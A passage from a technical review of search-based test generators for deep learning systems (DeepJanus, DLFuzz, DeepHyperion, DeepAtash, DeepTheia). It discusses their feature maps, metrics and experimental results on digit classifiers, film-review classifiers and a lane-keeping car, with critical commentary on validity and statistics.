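where e is the sideways banking of the road, f is the share of the car's weight that sideways tyre friction must supply, V is the speed in miles per hour, and R is the radius in feet. Iowa DOT's *Superelevation* (2024), from the equivalent manual in Iowa, sets the maximum f at 0.32 for 15 miles per hour. On a road without banking, this gives R = 225 / (15 × 0.32) = 46.9 feet, which rounds up to the 47 feet that Riccio and Tonella used.

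Iowa DOT explains that the limit often depends on the driver's comfort rather than on the vehicle or the road, so it does not mark the point where tyres lose their grip. The 1994 edition of the national guideline, quoted in the University of Idaho's *Minimum Radius*, similarly warns that sharper bends would need impractical banking or more friction than many drivers find comfortable.

The guideline also assumes a particular speed. The invalid roads from the good driver had an average minimum radius of 37.4 feet. A bend that sharp needs a friction factor of 0.40 at the test speed of 15 miles per hour, which is over the limit, but only 0.32 at about 13 miles per hour. A human driver would probably slow down slightly and get round. Most people would still recognise it as a road, so human judges might accept many of the 314 rejected roads as valid.

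The threshold also depends on the slope of the surface. TxDOT lists a minimum radius of 42 feet for a bend with 4% banking, and 50 feet where the road slopes the wrong way by 2%, as the outer lane does on a road that falls from the centre to both edges. The 47-foot value suits the simulator's flat roads. Under the 50-foot rule, the good driver would have no valid failures, and many of the poor driver's 56 valid failures, whose average radius was 49.3 feet, would become invalid. The contrast between the two drivers would probably remain under any of these thresholds, though the percentages would change.

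The check is also limited to a road's sharpest bend, which may not be where the car left its lane. If a car handles a 40-foot bend and then drifts out of its lane on a wide one, the road counts as invalid even though the failure occurred on an ordinary stretch. Checking the radius where the car failed would distinguish such failures from those on bends that are too sharp.

### The size of the frontier

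Judging validity takes people or an outside standard, so Riccio and Tonella also looked for a measure that a program can calculate. They chose the radius of the frontier, which is the average distance between the inputs on the frontier and a simple reference input. The reference for a road is a straight road, and the reference for a digit is the same digit in Freestyle Script, a font that resembles handwriting. The radius should be larger for a system that keeps working on inputs farther from the reference.

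| Average distance from the reference | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, correctly read member | 10.575 | 10.284 |
| Digits, misread member | 10.597 | 10.328 |
| Roads, car stays in lane | 55.968 | 52.853 |
| Roads, car leaves lane | 57.236 | 55.565 |

The good version has the larger radius in every row, as expected, but the gaps are small, at 2.6% for misread digits. Riccio and Tonella call the differences significant, which is justified for the digits because the results varied little between runs. It is less clearly justified for the roads on which the car left its lane, where the p-value of 0.093 is above their threshold of 0.05. They reached the same conclusions with other reference inputs.

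A second survey gives more convincing evidence that the frontiers differ. Forty workers took part, and two of them made each side-by-side comparison of failing inputs from the good and poor versions. They chose the digit that was easier to recognise or the road that was easier to drive. Riccio and Tonella reported that both workers found the poor classifier's digit easier in 77% of comparisons and the good classifier's in 4%, and that they disagreed in the other 19%. For roads, both chose the poor version's in 79% of comparisons and the good version's in 9%, and they disagreed in 12%. A developer choosing between two versions of a system could therefore learn a good deal by looking at where each one starts to fail.

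### Comparison with DLFuzz

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, the tool that adds faint noise to pixels, because DLFuzz also looks for failures close to existing inputs. As Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) explain in *DLFuzz*, the tool calculates which pixel changes would both raise the classifier's confidence in competing labels and activate selected neurons. It applies a small change of this kind and repeats the process until the label changes. It builds further on an altered image only if the image increases neuron coverage and remains very close to the original.

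Starting from the same 5s, DLFuzz produced failures at an average distance from the reference of 9.889 for the good classifier and 9.976 for the poor one. The difference is not statistically significant, and the good classifier should have had the larger distance. DeepJanus's distances were clearly larger and in the expected order, at 10.597 for the good classifier and 10.328 for the poor one. Riccio and Tonella conclude that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly.

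The comparison partly reflects the tools' different purposes. DLFuzz barely changes its seeds, so its radius is probably close to the distance between the font's 5 and unaltered handwritten 5s. That would explain why DLFuzz's radius is almost the same for the good and poor classifiers. It also suggests that most of DeepJanus's radius comes from the seeds, and that mutations add only about 0.7 for the good classifier and 0.35 for the poor one.

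Those small additions may hide larger changes to the images. If a mutation alters parts of the image unrelated to the seed's difference from the font, the distances combine like the sides of a right triangle. Going from 9.889 to 10.597 would then take a change of very roughly 3.8, and from 9.976 to 10.328 a change of about 2.7. Measuring distance from each seed instead of from a font would show more clearly how much reshaping a classifier tolerates.

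A larger radius also has a drawback. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 failures that DLFuzz generated in their own experiments and found none in which the alteration had changed what the image showed. DeepJanus does not match that, since people misread 29 digits in the survey. Riccio and Tonella consider DeepJanus's images more realistic because they look like pen strokes, while DLFuzz's look blurred and noisy, but they support this with example images rather than a survey. A tester who needs the original label to stay correct has good reason to prefer DLFuzz's faint noise, while DeepJanus is more useful for finding new digit shapes that a classifier gets wrong.

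## DeepHyperion and the map of input features

DeepJanus returns a list of input pairs, so a developer has to look through it to find what the failures have in common. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues presented in 2021, sorts its tests as it generates them by placing them on a feature map, a grid whose axes are measurable properties such as the boldness and rotation of a digit. Each cell holds the test with that combination of properties that fails worst or, if none fails, comes closest to failing. The developer can then see on the map whether failures cluster, for example among thin, left-leaning digits.

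### MAP-Elites

The algorithm that fills the map comes from evolutionary computation. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, named it MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. An elite is the best solution found so far with a given combination of features.

Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm looks for the best solution of each kind, whereas most search algorithms return one best solution or a few that trade one goal against another. In their example, an engineer wants fast robots and wants to see how speed varies with height and weight. MAP-Elites divides height and weight into intervals and looks for the fastest robot in every combination of the two. An ordinary search would drop a slow, heavy robot once it had found a faster light one, but MAP-Elites replaces the heavy robot only with a faster one of about the same height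 and weight. Mouret and Clune call this kind of search illumination because it shows what is achievable in every region of the map.

The algorithm starts with random solutions, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies the solution in it, changes the copy slightly, and measures the result. The changed copy goes to the cell that matches its own features, which may not be its parent's cell. If that cell is empty, the copy stays. If it is occupied, the algorithm keeps the better performer and discards the other.

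Because offspring often land outside their parent's cell, progress in one part of the map can help another. A good tall robot may descend from a mediocre short one that a search for tall robots alone would have missed. According to Mouret and Clune, this often lets MAP-Elites find a better overall solution than algorithms that look only for the single best one, although they published the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments.

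Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists, as when physical laws rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to find one that exists. Readers can't tell from the map which reason applies.

### How DeepHyperion fills its map

DeepHyperion applies this cycle to test inputs. It uses the curve model of digits and the spline model of roads, with the same mutation sizes as DeepJanus. An input's performance is how close it comes to causing a failure, which DeepHyperion measures much as DeepJanus does. For a digit, it uses the classifier's margin, and for a road, the car's smallest distance from the edge of its lane. Each cell keeps the input with the lowest value.

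The search on digits starts from 900 seed images of the digit 5. DeepHyperion measures all of them and selects 800 that are well spread over the map. It picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the seed farthest from those already selected. Distance is the number of cells along one axis plus the number along the other (the Manhattan distance). For roads, it selects 24 of 40 random seeds in the same way.

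Suppose a cell holds a 5 with a margin of 0.20. A mutant that lands in the cell with a margin of 0.35 does not replace it, because the classifier is more confident about the mutant. A misclassified mutant with a margin of −0.10 does replace it, and a later one with a margin of −0.60 replaces that mutant. But DeepHyperion ignores margins when it chooses parents. A 5 that the classifier recognizes with complete confidence is as likely to be chosen as one it almost misclassifies, because the confidently classified 5 may be the only input near an unexplored part of the map.

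### Placing a digit on the map

DeepHyperion calculates the coordinates of a cell with the formula

xᵢ = ⌊αᵢ × vᵢ⌋

where vᵢ is the input's value on feature i, αᵢ is a constant that sets the width of the cells, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A suitable αᵢ is the desired number of cells divided by the range the feature is likely to cover.

The ranges come from a follow-up study. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, drew maps on which boldness runs from 0 to 207 light pixels and rotation from −181 to 182, with negative values for digits that lean left. For 25 cells per axis, α is 25/207, or about 0.121, for boldness and 25/363, or about 0.069, for rotation. Take a 5 with 90 light pixels and a rotation of −40. Its coordinates are

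boldness: ⌊0.121 × 90⌋ = ⌊10.9⌋ = 10

rotation: ⌊0.069 × (−40)⌋ = ⌊−2.8⌋ = −3

so it competes for cell (10, −3). Each boldness interval is about eight pixels wide. If a mutation thickens the stroke and raises the count to 92, the mutant moves to interval 11 and no longer competes with its parent.

The map starts with no cells and grows as the search finds new values. If the first input is at (2, 3) and a later one is at (5, 1), the map expands to cover columns 2 to 5 and rows 1 to 3, giving 12 cells, two of them filled. Maps from different runs therefore differ in size. To compare them, Zohdinasab and colleagues rescale each axis to at most 25 cells between the lowest and highest values that any of the compared tools produced.

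### Failures, cells and spread

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy and a lane-keeping network trained on 30 random roads. They ran every tool 30 times for one hour each on digits and 10 times for ten hours each on driving. DeepHyperion used two features at a time to keep the maps easy to read. Some of the driving features describe the road, such as the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest bend. Others describe the drive, namely the car's average position in the lane and how much the steering angle varied.

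| System | Tool, with the axes of its map | Average failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 43 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion, lane position and turns | 213 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion, lane position and steering variation | 183 |
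| Driving | DeepHyperion, lane position and sharpest bend | 161 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion, turns and sharpest bend | 143 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion, turns and steering variation | 140 |
| Driving | DeepJanus | 5 |

The choice of axes alone changes the digit total by a factor of six, with the same classifier, kind of seeds and mutations.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted the cells that contained at least one failure, because the total number of failures measures little of their variety. On digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells on each map, and on the map of rotation and boldness it had over 250 more such cells than the next best tool. On driving, its average ranged from 10.5 cells to 53.4. The highest average was on the map of lane position and steering variation, where DeepJanus averaged about five.

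The result is similar if we count all filled cells, including those whose tests pass. DeepHyperion filled up to eight times as many cells as the other tools on digits, and at least 47.7 more cells than DeepJanus on each driving map.

The last measure, sparseness, describes how far apart the cells are by averaging each cell's distance to the cell farthest from it. With failures at (2, 3), (5, 1) and (4, 3), the farthest distances are 5, 5 and 3, so sparseness is 4.3. DeepHyperion's failures were significantly more spread out than those of the other tools on all three digit maps and four of the five driving maps. A single outlier can raise sparseness a lot because it is the farthest cell for most of the others, so the follow-up study added the plain average distance between cells.

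### How fair the totals are

Comparing DeepHyperion's 7,292 failures with DeepJanus's 43 is unfair because DeepJanus's archive filters out similar pairs. DeepHyperion's failures lie on a map of about 625 cells, an average of more than eleven per cell, so many are probably slight variations on one another. The comparison with DLFuzz does not have this problem, because DLFuzz reports every failure it finds.

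In the follow-up study, Zohdinasab and colleagues corrected for this by also placing the inputs that DeepJanus had generated and discarded on the map. DeepHyperion still had failures in significantly more digit cells than DeepJanus or DLFuzz, but the largest lead in filled cells for either DeepHyperion or its improved version fell from eightfold to about threefold. On driving, DeepJanus with its discarded inputs matched the improved version of DeepHyperion in failing cells on two of the three maps. Much of the gap in the original driving result, 5 failures against 140 or more, therefore came from not counting the inputs DeepJanus discards.

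Two biases remain after this correction. DeepHyperion searches for inputs that fill the map on which the study then scores it, whereas DeepJanus rewards differences in pixels or road shape without using the map's axes. The rescaling also favours whichever tool produces the most extreme inputs, because their values set the ends of the axes. If one tool's digits range from 0 to 207 light pixels and another's from 60 to 120, the second tool can reach only eight of the 25 boldness columns, however varied its digits are within that range. The first tool's wider range is a merit only if its most extreme images are still recognisable as digits.

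### Failure probability in each cell

The map of elites shows one input per cell, but a single failure could be a fluke. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore also calculate a failure probability for each cell, which is the fraction of failures among all the inputs the search generated there, averaged over the runs.

With few inputs, this share is unreliable, so they add a confidence interval. If a share p of n inputs fail, the lower end of the Wilson interval is

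(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A cell counts as very likely to cause failures if its probability is above 0.8 and this lower end is above 0.65.

At 95% confidence, a cell with 9 failures in 10 inputs misses the threshold because its lower bound is about 0.60. A cell with 18 failures in 20 inputs has the same failure rate but passes because its lower bound is about 0.70. If every input in a cell fails, eight inputs are enough to pass.

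The maps showed several such regions for the digit classifier. Thin digits that leaned left caused errors very often, as did thin digits that were broken into pieces. The car had one clear region where it drove close to the edge of the lane and its steering varied a lot, and another where it drove close to the edge on a road with a very sharp bend. The map of two road features, turns and sharpest bend, had no region of high probability. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of the car's behaviour may therefore characterise failures better.

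That conclusion has a weakness, because an axis that measures average lane position also partly measures failure. A car that stays near the edge of its lane throughout a drive is more likely to cross it, and the failure score is based on the car's distance to the lane's centre. The axis helps a developer recognise a bad drive, but it does not identify which roads to avoid or add to the training data. The road features could identify those roads, but their map showed no clear pattern.

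The probabilities also describe only the inputs the search generates, not digits or roads in general. DeepHyperion sometimes selects and mutates a failing input that already occupies a cell. Moving one control point by at most 0.6 pixels often leaves the mutant in the same cell and still misread. Twenty inputs in a cell may therefore be slight variations of one another. The Wilson formula assumes they are independent trials, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

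On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the follow-up study found failures in an average of 61 cells where the classifier had labelled every training image correctly, so thin or broken strokes alone do not necessarily cause misclassification. A dark cell means that the search produced mostly failures there, and a developer would have to look at the inputs to find out why.

### Failures that no one else read

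The 2021 DeepHyperion study did not include a human check of whether the generated inputs were valid. Zohdinasab and colleagues argue that mutating curves keeps the digits realistic, and they count an input as a failure whenever the classifier's answer differs from the seed's label. But they also note that the bold 5s are hard to recognise when part of the stroke closes into a circle, because they can look like a 6 or a 9. The classifier may therefore have been correct in some of the recorded failures.

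DeepHyperion's search makes such cases more likely than DeepJanus's does. DeepJanus does not reward making a misread digit more confidently misread, but the original DeepHyperion keeps the most confidently misread input in each cell. Suppose a cell holds an odd-looking 5 that the classifier narrowly takes for a 6, with a margin of −0.05. A mutant that has become a clean 6 might have a margin of −0.95, so it would replace the 5, even though the 5 was the real test of the classifier.

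Empty cells create a similar pressure, because the map always keeps an input with features that no earlier one had, whatever its margin. The search can therefore fill new cells by making digits thinner, more tilted or more broken than any before. The original version also set no limit on how far a digit could differ from its seed, as long as its control points stayed inside the image.

Nobody knows how many of the 7,292 failures came from inputs whose correct label had changed. People misread about a sixth of the DeepJanus digits in the earlier survey, and DeepHyperion's search goes further past the frontier, so the share of its failures with changed labels could well be higher.

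### DeepHyperion-CS: choosing more productive parents

The follow-up study introduced DeepHyperion-CS, which changes how the search picks parents. Random selection picks inputs whose mutants never enter the map as often as those whose mutants regularly fill or improve cells. DeepHyperion-CS gives each input on the map a contribution score (the "CS" in its name), which is the number of its mutants that have entered the map divided by the number of times the search has selected it. An input selected four times with one mutant that entered the map has a score of 0.25. An input not yet selected has a score of 1, so new inputs get an early chance of selection.

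The search ranks the inputs by this score and favours those near the top. Zohdinasab and colleagues use linear ranking with a setting of 1.5, which makes the highest-ranked input three times as likely to be selected as the lowest. They use the ranking for half of the selections and choose at random for the rest, which reduces the overall ratio to five to three. This mild preference leaves unproductive inputs some chance of producing something new.

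DeepHyperion-CS also makes two changes that affect validity. It gives every failure the same score, −0.1, so a clean 6 can no longer replace an odd-looking 5 that the classifier already misreads. It also limits how far a digit's pixels may differ from the seed's, which reduces but does not eliminate drift towards other digits.

On digits, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells on each map, significantly more than DeepHyperion. The gain was largest on the map of rotation and discontinuity, where it found failures in over 120 more cells. Many of these cells held strongly left-leaning digits, with rotations below −60, which DeepHyperion had missed. On the same map, the area under the curve of failing cells over time was 65% larger than for the second-best tool, so DeepHyperion-CS found more failures and found them sooner. On driving, it found failures in significantly more cells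 than DeepHyperion on two of the three maps. Across both systems, it filled significantly more cells on four of six maps.

The driving gains are less certain than the digit gains because Zohdinasab and colleagues did not fix the number of driving runs in advance. They ran each driving experiment 10 to 20 times. After the tenth run, they stopped as soon as the difference between the two versions became significant, or once they had enough runs to accept that there was none. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces false positives more often than the nominal 5%. The digit experiments always had 30 runs, so this problem does not affect them.

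The driving comparison also included AsFault, the road generator designed to cause as many failures as possible, but it caused almost none. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that it may suit higher speeds and longer roads than those in their experiment. They had cut its long roads into segments to place them on the same map.

### DeepAtash: aiming at one cell

A developer may learn after release that users often send inputs that were rare in the training data, such as very thin digits that lean left. An illumination search explores the whole map, so it may produce only a few tests of that kind. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) presented a generator that targets a single cell of the map.

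The developer specifies the range of each feature. As Zohdinasab explains in the 2024 dissertation, DeepAtash then scores each input on three things: its distance from the target cell, its closeness to failure, and its difference from the tests already found. The distance is the number of cells between the input and the target along each axis, rounded up and added together. If the target covers 60 to 70 light pixels and rotations from −100 to −80, a digit with 84 light pixels and a rotation of −55 is

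⌈14/10⌉ + ⌈25/20⌉ = 2 + 2 = 4

cells away, where these brackets mean rounding up.

DeepAtash keeps an archive of inputs that lie in the target cell or one cell away. Once the archive is full, a new input is added only if it ranks above the worst one there. DeepAtash ranks inputs first by distance to the target, then by closeness to failure, then by difference from the other tests. At the end, it discards every input that the system under test handles correctly.

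Zohdinasab compared six versions. Half selected inputs by distance to the target alone, and half balanced all three scores with NSGA-II, the multi-goal method that DeepJanus uses. Within each half, one version measured the difference between raw inputs, one between heatmaps of the parts that most influenced the network's answer, and one between latent vectors. NSGA-II with latent vectors worked best overall. The heatmap versions mostly did worst, perhaps because heatmaps take time to compute and leave out part of the input.

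The experiments covered digits and film reviews. For reviews, the system under test was a network that classifies text as positive or negative. DeepAtash mutated words and sentences instead of control points. It replaced a word with a synonym, added a synonym after an adjective, or repeated a sentence. The map's axes were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

Zohdinasab chose three kinds of target from the failure-probability maps of DeepHyperion-CS: cells that passed the threshold for high failure probability, filled cells with a probability of 0.8 or less, and empty cells next to filled ones. Each target had ten one-hour runs.

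On digits, DeepAtash produced an average of 16.0 failures in the target cell, compared with 1.4 for DeepHyperion-CS. On reviews, the averages were 19.5 and 1.7. In the empty digit cells, DeepAtash averaged about 13 failures where DeepHyperion-CS had none, so at least some cells that an illumination search leaves empty are reachable. DeepHyperion-CS found more failures than DeepAtash in only one target cell, a digit cell defined by discontinuity and rotation, where it found 2.4 and DeepAtash found 1.2.

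The 2023 paper reports that DeepAtash found up to 29 times as many targeted failures as the baseline. The averages in the dissertation give a ratio of about 12, which is more representative because the largest ratios come from cells where the baseline found almost nothing. Even the averages somewhat overstate DeepAtash's advantage. Zohdinasab chose only cells in which DeepHyperion-CS had produced few inputs or none, so the baseline was certain to do poorly. This is a reasonable way to imitate a developer's need for missing data, but it is weak evidence of how the tools would compare on cells chosen at random.

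### Training on the targeted failures

Zohdinasab then used the inputs that caused failures to improve the networks. He added half of these inputs to the original training data for a few more rounds of training and kept the other half for testing. The digit classifier had misclassified all the test inputs before retraining. Afterwards, it gave at least 99.0% of them the intended label, and its accuracy on ordinary MNIST images rose from 99.11% to about 99.23%. The review classifier's accuracy rose from zero to at least 97.3% on the generated texts and from 88.2% to 89.6% on ordinary ones.

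The scores are near-perfect partly because the two halves are alike, as both come from the same searches in the same small region of the map. The extra training itself may explain some of the rise on ordinary images, because the comparison was with the network before any extra training, not with one trained for the same extra rounds on the original data alone.

Retraining also depends more heavily on label preservation than testing does. If a 5 has turned into a 6 but keeps the label "5", a tester wastes some time on it, but a network trained on it learns a mistake. DeepAtash limits a digit's distance from its seed, as DeepHyperion-CS does, and limits how much the number of sentiment words in a review may change. Zohdinasab inspected a set of the generated inputs by hand and found all of them valid, with their labels intact. This is more evidence than the DeepHyperion study offered, but people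 tend to see what they know an image is supposed to show, so judges without that knowledge would provide stronger evidence.

### Predicting drives instead of simulating them

DeepAtash works poorly when each test takes minutes. On three driving targets, with ten hours per run, it found no failures in or next to the target cell in any run. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) therefore introduces a surrogate model, a quick approximation that uses the shape of the road to predict how a drive will go. The resulting tool is called DeepAtash-LR, after the linear regression that makes the predictions.

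DeepAtash-LR first simulates some roads and uses the results to fit three linear formulas, which predict the car's average lane position, its steering variation and its closeness to failure. It then applies the formulas to new roads and simulates only those it predicts will fall in or next to the target cell. It decides whether to archive a road based on the simulated drive, so a wrong prediction can waste time or miss a good road but cannot create a false failure.

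Zohdinasab reports a comparison of the linear formula with the alternative, a small neural network. The formula predicted lane position with a mean squared error of 4.8, compared with 2,837 for the network. The network predicted closeness to failure better, but it was worse on the other two quantities and took longer to train.

With the surrogate, the search completed about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many rounds in the same ten hours, and it found failures in all three target cells that DeepAtash had missed. Over eight targets, the version with NSGA-II averaged 3.8 failures in the target cell, while DeepHyperion-CS averaged 0.06. The paper's figure of about 60 times as many failures comes from this comparison. The baseline is again tiny, since DeepHyperion-CS found one failure in ten runs for five of the targets and none for the other three. DeepAtash-LR also found no failures in one target, an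 empty cell defined by the number of turns and steering variation, though it found failures in neighbouring cells.

Retraining helped the car less than it had helped the classifiers. The car had always failed on the generated roads held back for testing, and after retraining it stayed in its lane on 57% to 75% of them, depending on the features. On ten random roads that it had always completed before, it now succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Zohdinasab considers this loss statistically negligible, but ten roads are too few to rule out a small loss. Because the road model still doesn't limit how sharp a bend can be, some of the retraining may have taught the car to take bends too sharp for a real highway.

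## Choosing and measuring the features of a map

The axes of a feature map determine where DeepHyperion searches and what a developer can learn from the result. Zohdinasab and colleagues want each axis to describe something that people recognise and a program can measure, so they choose the axes in two steps. First, people label sample inputs and agree on a list of features, a method known in qualitative research as open coding. The team then tries several metrics for each feature and keeps the one whose values best match the labels.

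### Labelling digits and roads

Three of the researchers who built DeepHyperion acted as assessors for the digits. They started with a pilot in which two assessors rated each of 30 random MNIST images. An assessor typed the name of a feature, such as "boldness", and a value from −2 for a very thin stroke to 2 for a very thick one. The web application listed the names that others had already entered, which kept the vocabulary consistent but may have drawn later assessors towards the first ideas.

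At a consensus meeting after the pilot, the assessors discussed ratings that were more than one point apart and agreed on what each feature meant. Boldness, smoothness and discontinuity came from the pilot, and rotation came up only at the meeting. Each assessor then rated another 200 images alone, which brought the total to 630.

Four assessors followed the same steps for roads, with 40 roads in the pilot and another 100 for each assessor, 440 in total. They saw each road from above, with the car and its field of view drawn in. As features, they chose smoothness (how gentle the bends are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many compass directions the road covers).

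Zohdinasab reports in the dissertation that labelling an image took up to a minute. The assessors made 660 ratings of digits and 480 of roads, so rating took at most about 11 hours for the digits and 8 hours for the roads. Holding the meetings, building the web application and designing the metrics took more time. The assessors were experts in testing neural networks. A team working on medical scans, for example, would need assessors who can read the scans.

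### Matching metrics to the labels

To compare a metric with the labels, Zohdinasab and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient. If xᵢ is the rating of input i, yᵢ is the metric's value for it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table lists the best metric for each feature. Agreement is the share of pilot inputs on which two assessors' ratings differed by at most one point.

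| Feature | Metric | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: discontinuity | Total length of the gaps between consecutive pieces of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit: boldness | Number of pixels brighter than 127 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit: rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to all pixels that are not black | Not measured | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the Bézier curves | 66% | 0.05 |
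| Road: orientation | Number of 10-degree sectors, out of 36, that the road's directions cover | 89.5% | 0.66 |
| Road: complexity | Number of changes of direction by more than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road: smoothness | Radius of the sharpest bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped smoothness as a feature of digits because neither people nor the metric could assess it reliably. Two people rating at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so 66% agreement is weak.

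The other metrics passed because their correlations were statistically significant. But with 630 images, any correlation above about 0.08 is significant at the 5% level. The test can reject a useless metric but may still pass a poor one, so the size of the correlation is more informative.

The follow-up study by Zohdinasab and colleagues lists 100% agreement for rotation, but according to a note, this means the assessors agreed on the feature's definition at the meeting. The pilot ratings were already complete by then, so nobody had checked whether two people would give the same digit a similar rotation.

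The follow-up study also replaced the radius of the sharpest bend with its inverse, the curvature. The strength of the correlation barely changed, but its sign flipped, from 0.58 to −0.60, because a higher curvature means a less smooth road. The change has a larger effect on the map. If radii from 0 to 500 metres are divided into 25 cells, each cell is 20 metres wide, so a hairpin with a radius of 8 metres and a milder bend of 18 metres share a cell, while most of the axis describes nearly straight roads that cause few failures. On a curvature axis from 0 to 0.125 per metre, also with 25 cells, the same two bends are about 14 cells apart.

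### Reading an axis with a correlation of 0.43

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is only 18% for rotation, compared with 45% for boldness and 81% for discontinuity. The correlation can also be used to estimate how often a metric and the assessors would order two randomly chosen digits the same way, such as by which leans further to the right. If ratings and metric values both followed bell curves, they would agree about 64% of the time for rotation, 73% for boldness and 86% for discontinuity, compared with 50% for guessing.

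A developer should therefore not draw strong conclusions from the difference between neighbouring columns of the rotation axis. A wide block of failures at the left end probably contains many left-leaning digits, but a single dark column may have little to do with tilt.

The correlation is probably low partly because the fitted line depends on the digit's shape as well as its tilt. For example, the line fitted to an upright 7 slopes because the 7's main stroke slopes. The 630 images came from all ten digit classes, whereas the published maps contain only 5s, so the metric may work better on those maps than one would expect from the correlation of 0.43. Errors in the ratings also lower the correlation, and only one person rated most of the images.

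Boldness has a similar problem. A stroke 60 pixels long and 2 wide covers about as many pixels as one 40 pixels long and 3 wide, so the metric can give a large, thin digit the same score as a small, bold one. Even the 0.90 correlation for discontinuity may be due largely to a few badly broken digits, because most MNIST digits have an unbroken stroke.

The assessors also rated only original MNIST images, while the search fills the map with mutated ones. Many of the failures are in cells that contain no training image. The correlations are least informative there, because nobody checked whether the metrics still match what people see in such unusual digits.

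### Features of the road and features of the drive

The number of turns is a structural feature, which describes the input and can be measured before the car moves. The variation in steering is a behavioural feature, so measuring it requires running the system. The assessors proposed only structural features for roads, so Zohdinasab and colleagues took two behavioural ones from an earlier study of driving quality by Gunel Jahangirova and colleagues. These were the standard deviation of the steering angle, as a measure of passenger comfort, and the car's average position in its lane, as a measure of safety. Neither went through the labelling procedure, so there is no correlation showing how well they match people's impression of a drive.

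In 2021, Zohdinasab and colleagues suggested that behavioural features describe failures better, because the map of turns and sharpest bend showed no clear failure region. But both driving maps that did show one used lane position as an axis, which largely measures the failure itself. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that averages 1.7 metres from the centre fails if it strays just 0.3 metres further once. Nearly all such drives will fail, whatever caused the car to be so far from the centre.

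Steering variation is a better candidate explanation because a car can swerve within its lane, or leave a bend while hardly steering. However, the follow-up study found that drives with the same steering variation could pass or fail depending on lane position.

The dissertation has evidence against the 2021 suggestion. Zohdinasab looked for target cells with a high probability of failure and found some in the map of turns and curvature, both structural features, but none in the map of turns and steering variation. Switching from radius to curvature may have helped by separating the tightest bends, though other parts of the experiment had also changed. Together, the two results suggest that the difference in 2021 came from lane position rather than from behavioural features in general. A fairer behavioural axis would measure only the part of the drive before the car starts to drift.

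### Whether people accept the features as explanations

Zohdinasab also tested whether feature values help people understand a failure. In an online survey, software engineering researchers saw ten images of the digit 5 that a classifier had misclassified. Each image came with three explanations, and participants could choose any that seemed plausible, or none. One explanation gave the digit's boldness, rotation and discontinuity. The other two were heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LIME. A second survey used film reviews that a classifier had wrongly labelled negative. Its features were the same three word counts that DeepAtash used.

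| Explanation chosen | Digits (29 respondents) | Reviews (19 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 31% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

For digits, "none" was the most common answer. In one image, the upper part of a 5 curved round until it resembled a 9. Of the 29 respondents, 23 chose the Integrated Gradients heatmap, which highlighted the pixels responsible, and only five chose the feature values. The three features, boldness, rotation and discontinuity, cannot describe a nearly closed loop even in combination, although this is one of the most common ways for a 5 to become another digit. The assessors had chosen features that describe how handwriting varies, and the procedure includes no check that these are the features that cause errors.

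The survey measures whether respondents find an explanation for an error plausible, which doesn't show that the explanation is correct. A respondent who sees a thin digit may accept thinness as the reason for an error even if the classifier labels other thin digits correctly.

### DeepTheia's automatic features

The labelling procedure requires people to name measurable features, which is hard for everyday photographs. Zohdinasab's dissertation therefore introduces DeepTheia, a generator that fills a map as DeepHyperion does but takes the map's axes from a neural network. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026) published an extended version as *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*.

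DeepTheia feeds each image to a network and records the activity of a late layer, which gives a long list of numbers describing shapes, colours and textures. The network can be the classifier under test or VGG16, a general-purpose network. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the list to two numbers. It finds the direction in which the lists for the training images vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. An image's positions along these two directions become its coordinates on a map of 25 by 25 cells.

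For digits, DeepTheia mutates the same curves as DeepHyperion. It has no input model for photographs, so it redraws them with a diffusion model, using a prompt such as "A photo of pizza" to keep the subject the same. The experiments covered two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy.

Zohdinasab judged the axes by how well they separated failures from correct answers. If a share p of the inputs in a cell fail, the cell's impurity is

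1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 0 if all inputs in the cell have the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them fail. With nine failures in ten, it is 0.18. The table gives averages over ten one-hour runs on the digit 5.

| Source of the axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| People: rotation and boldness | 289 | 0.031 |
| People: discontinuity and boldness | 269 | 0.070 |
| People: rotation and discontinuity | 279 | 0.083 |
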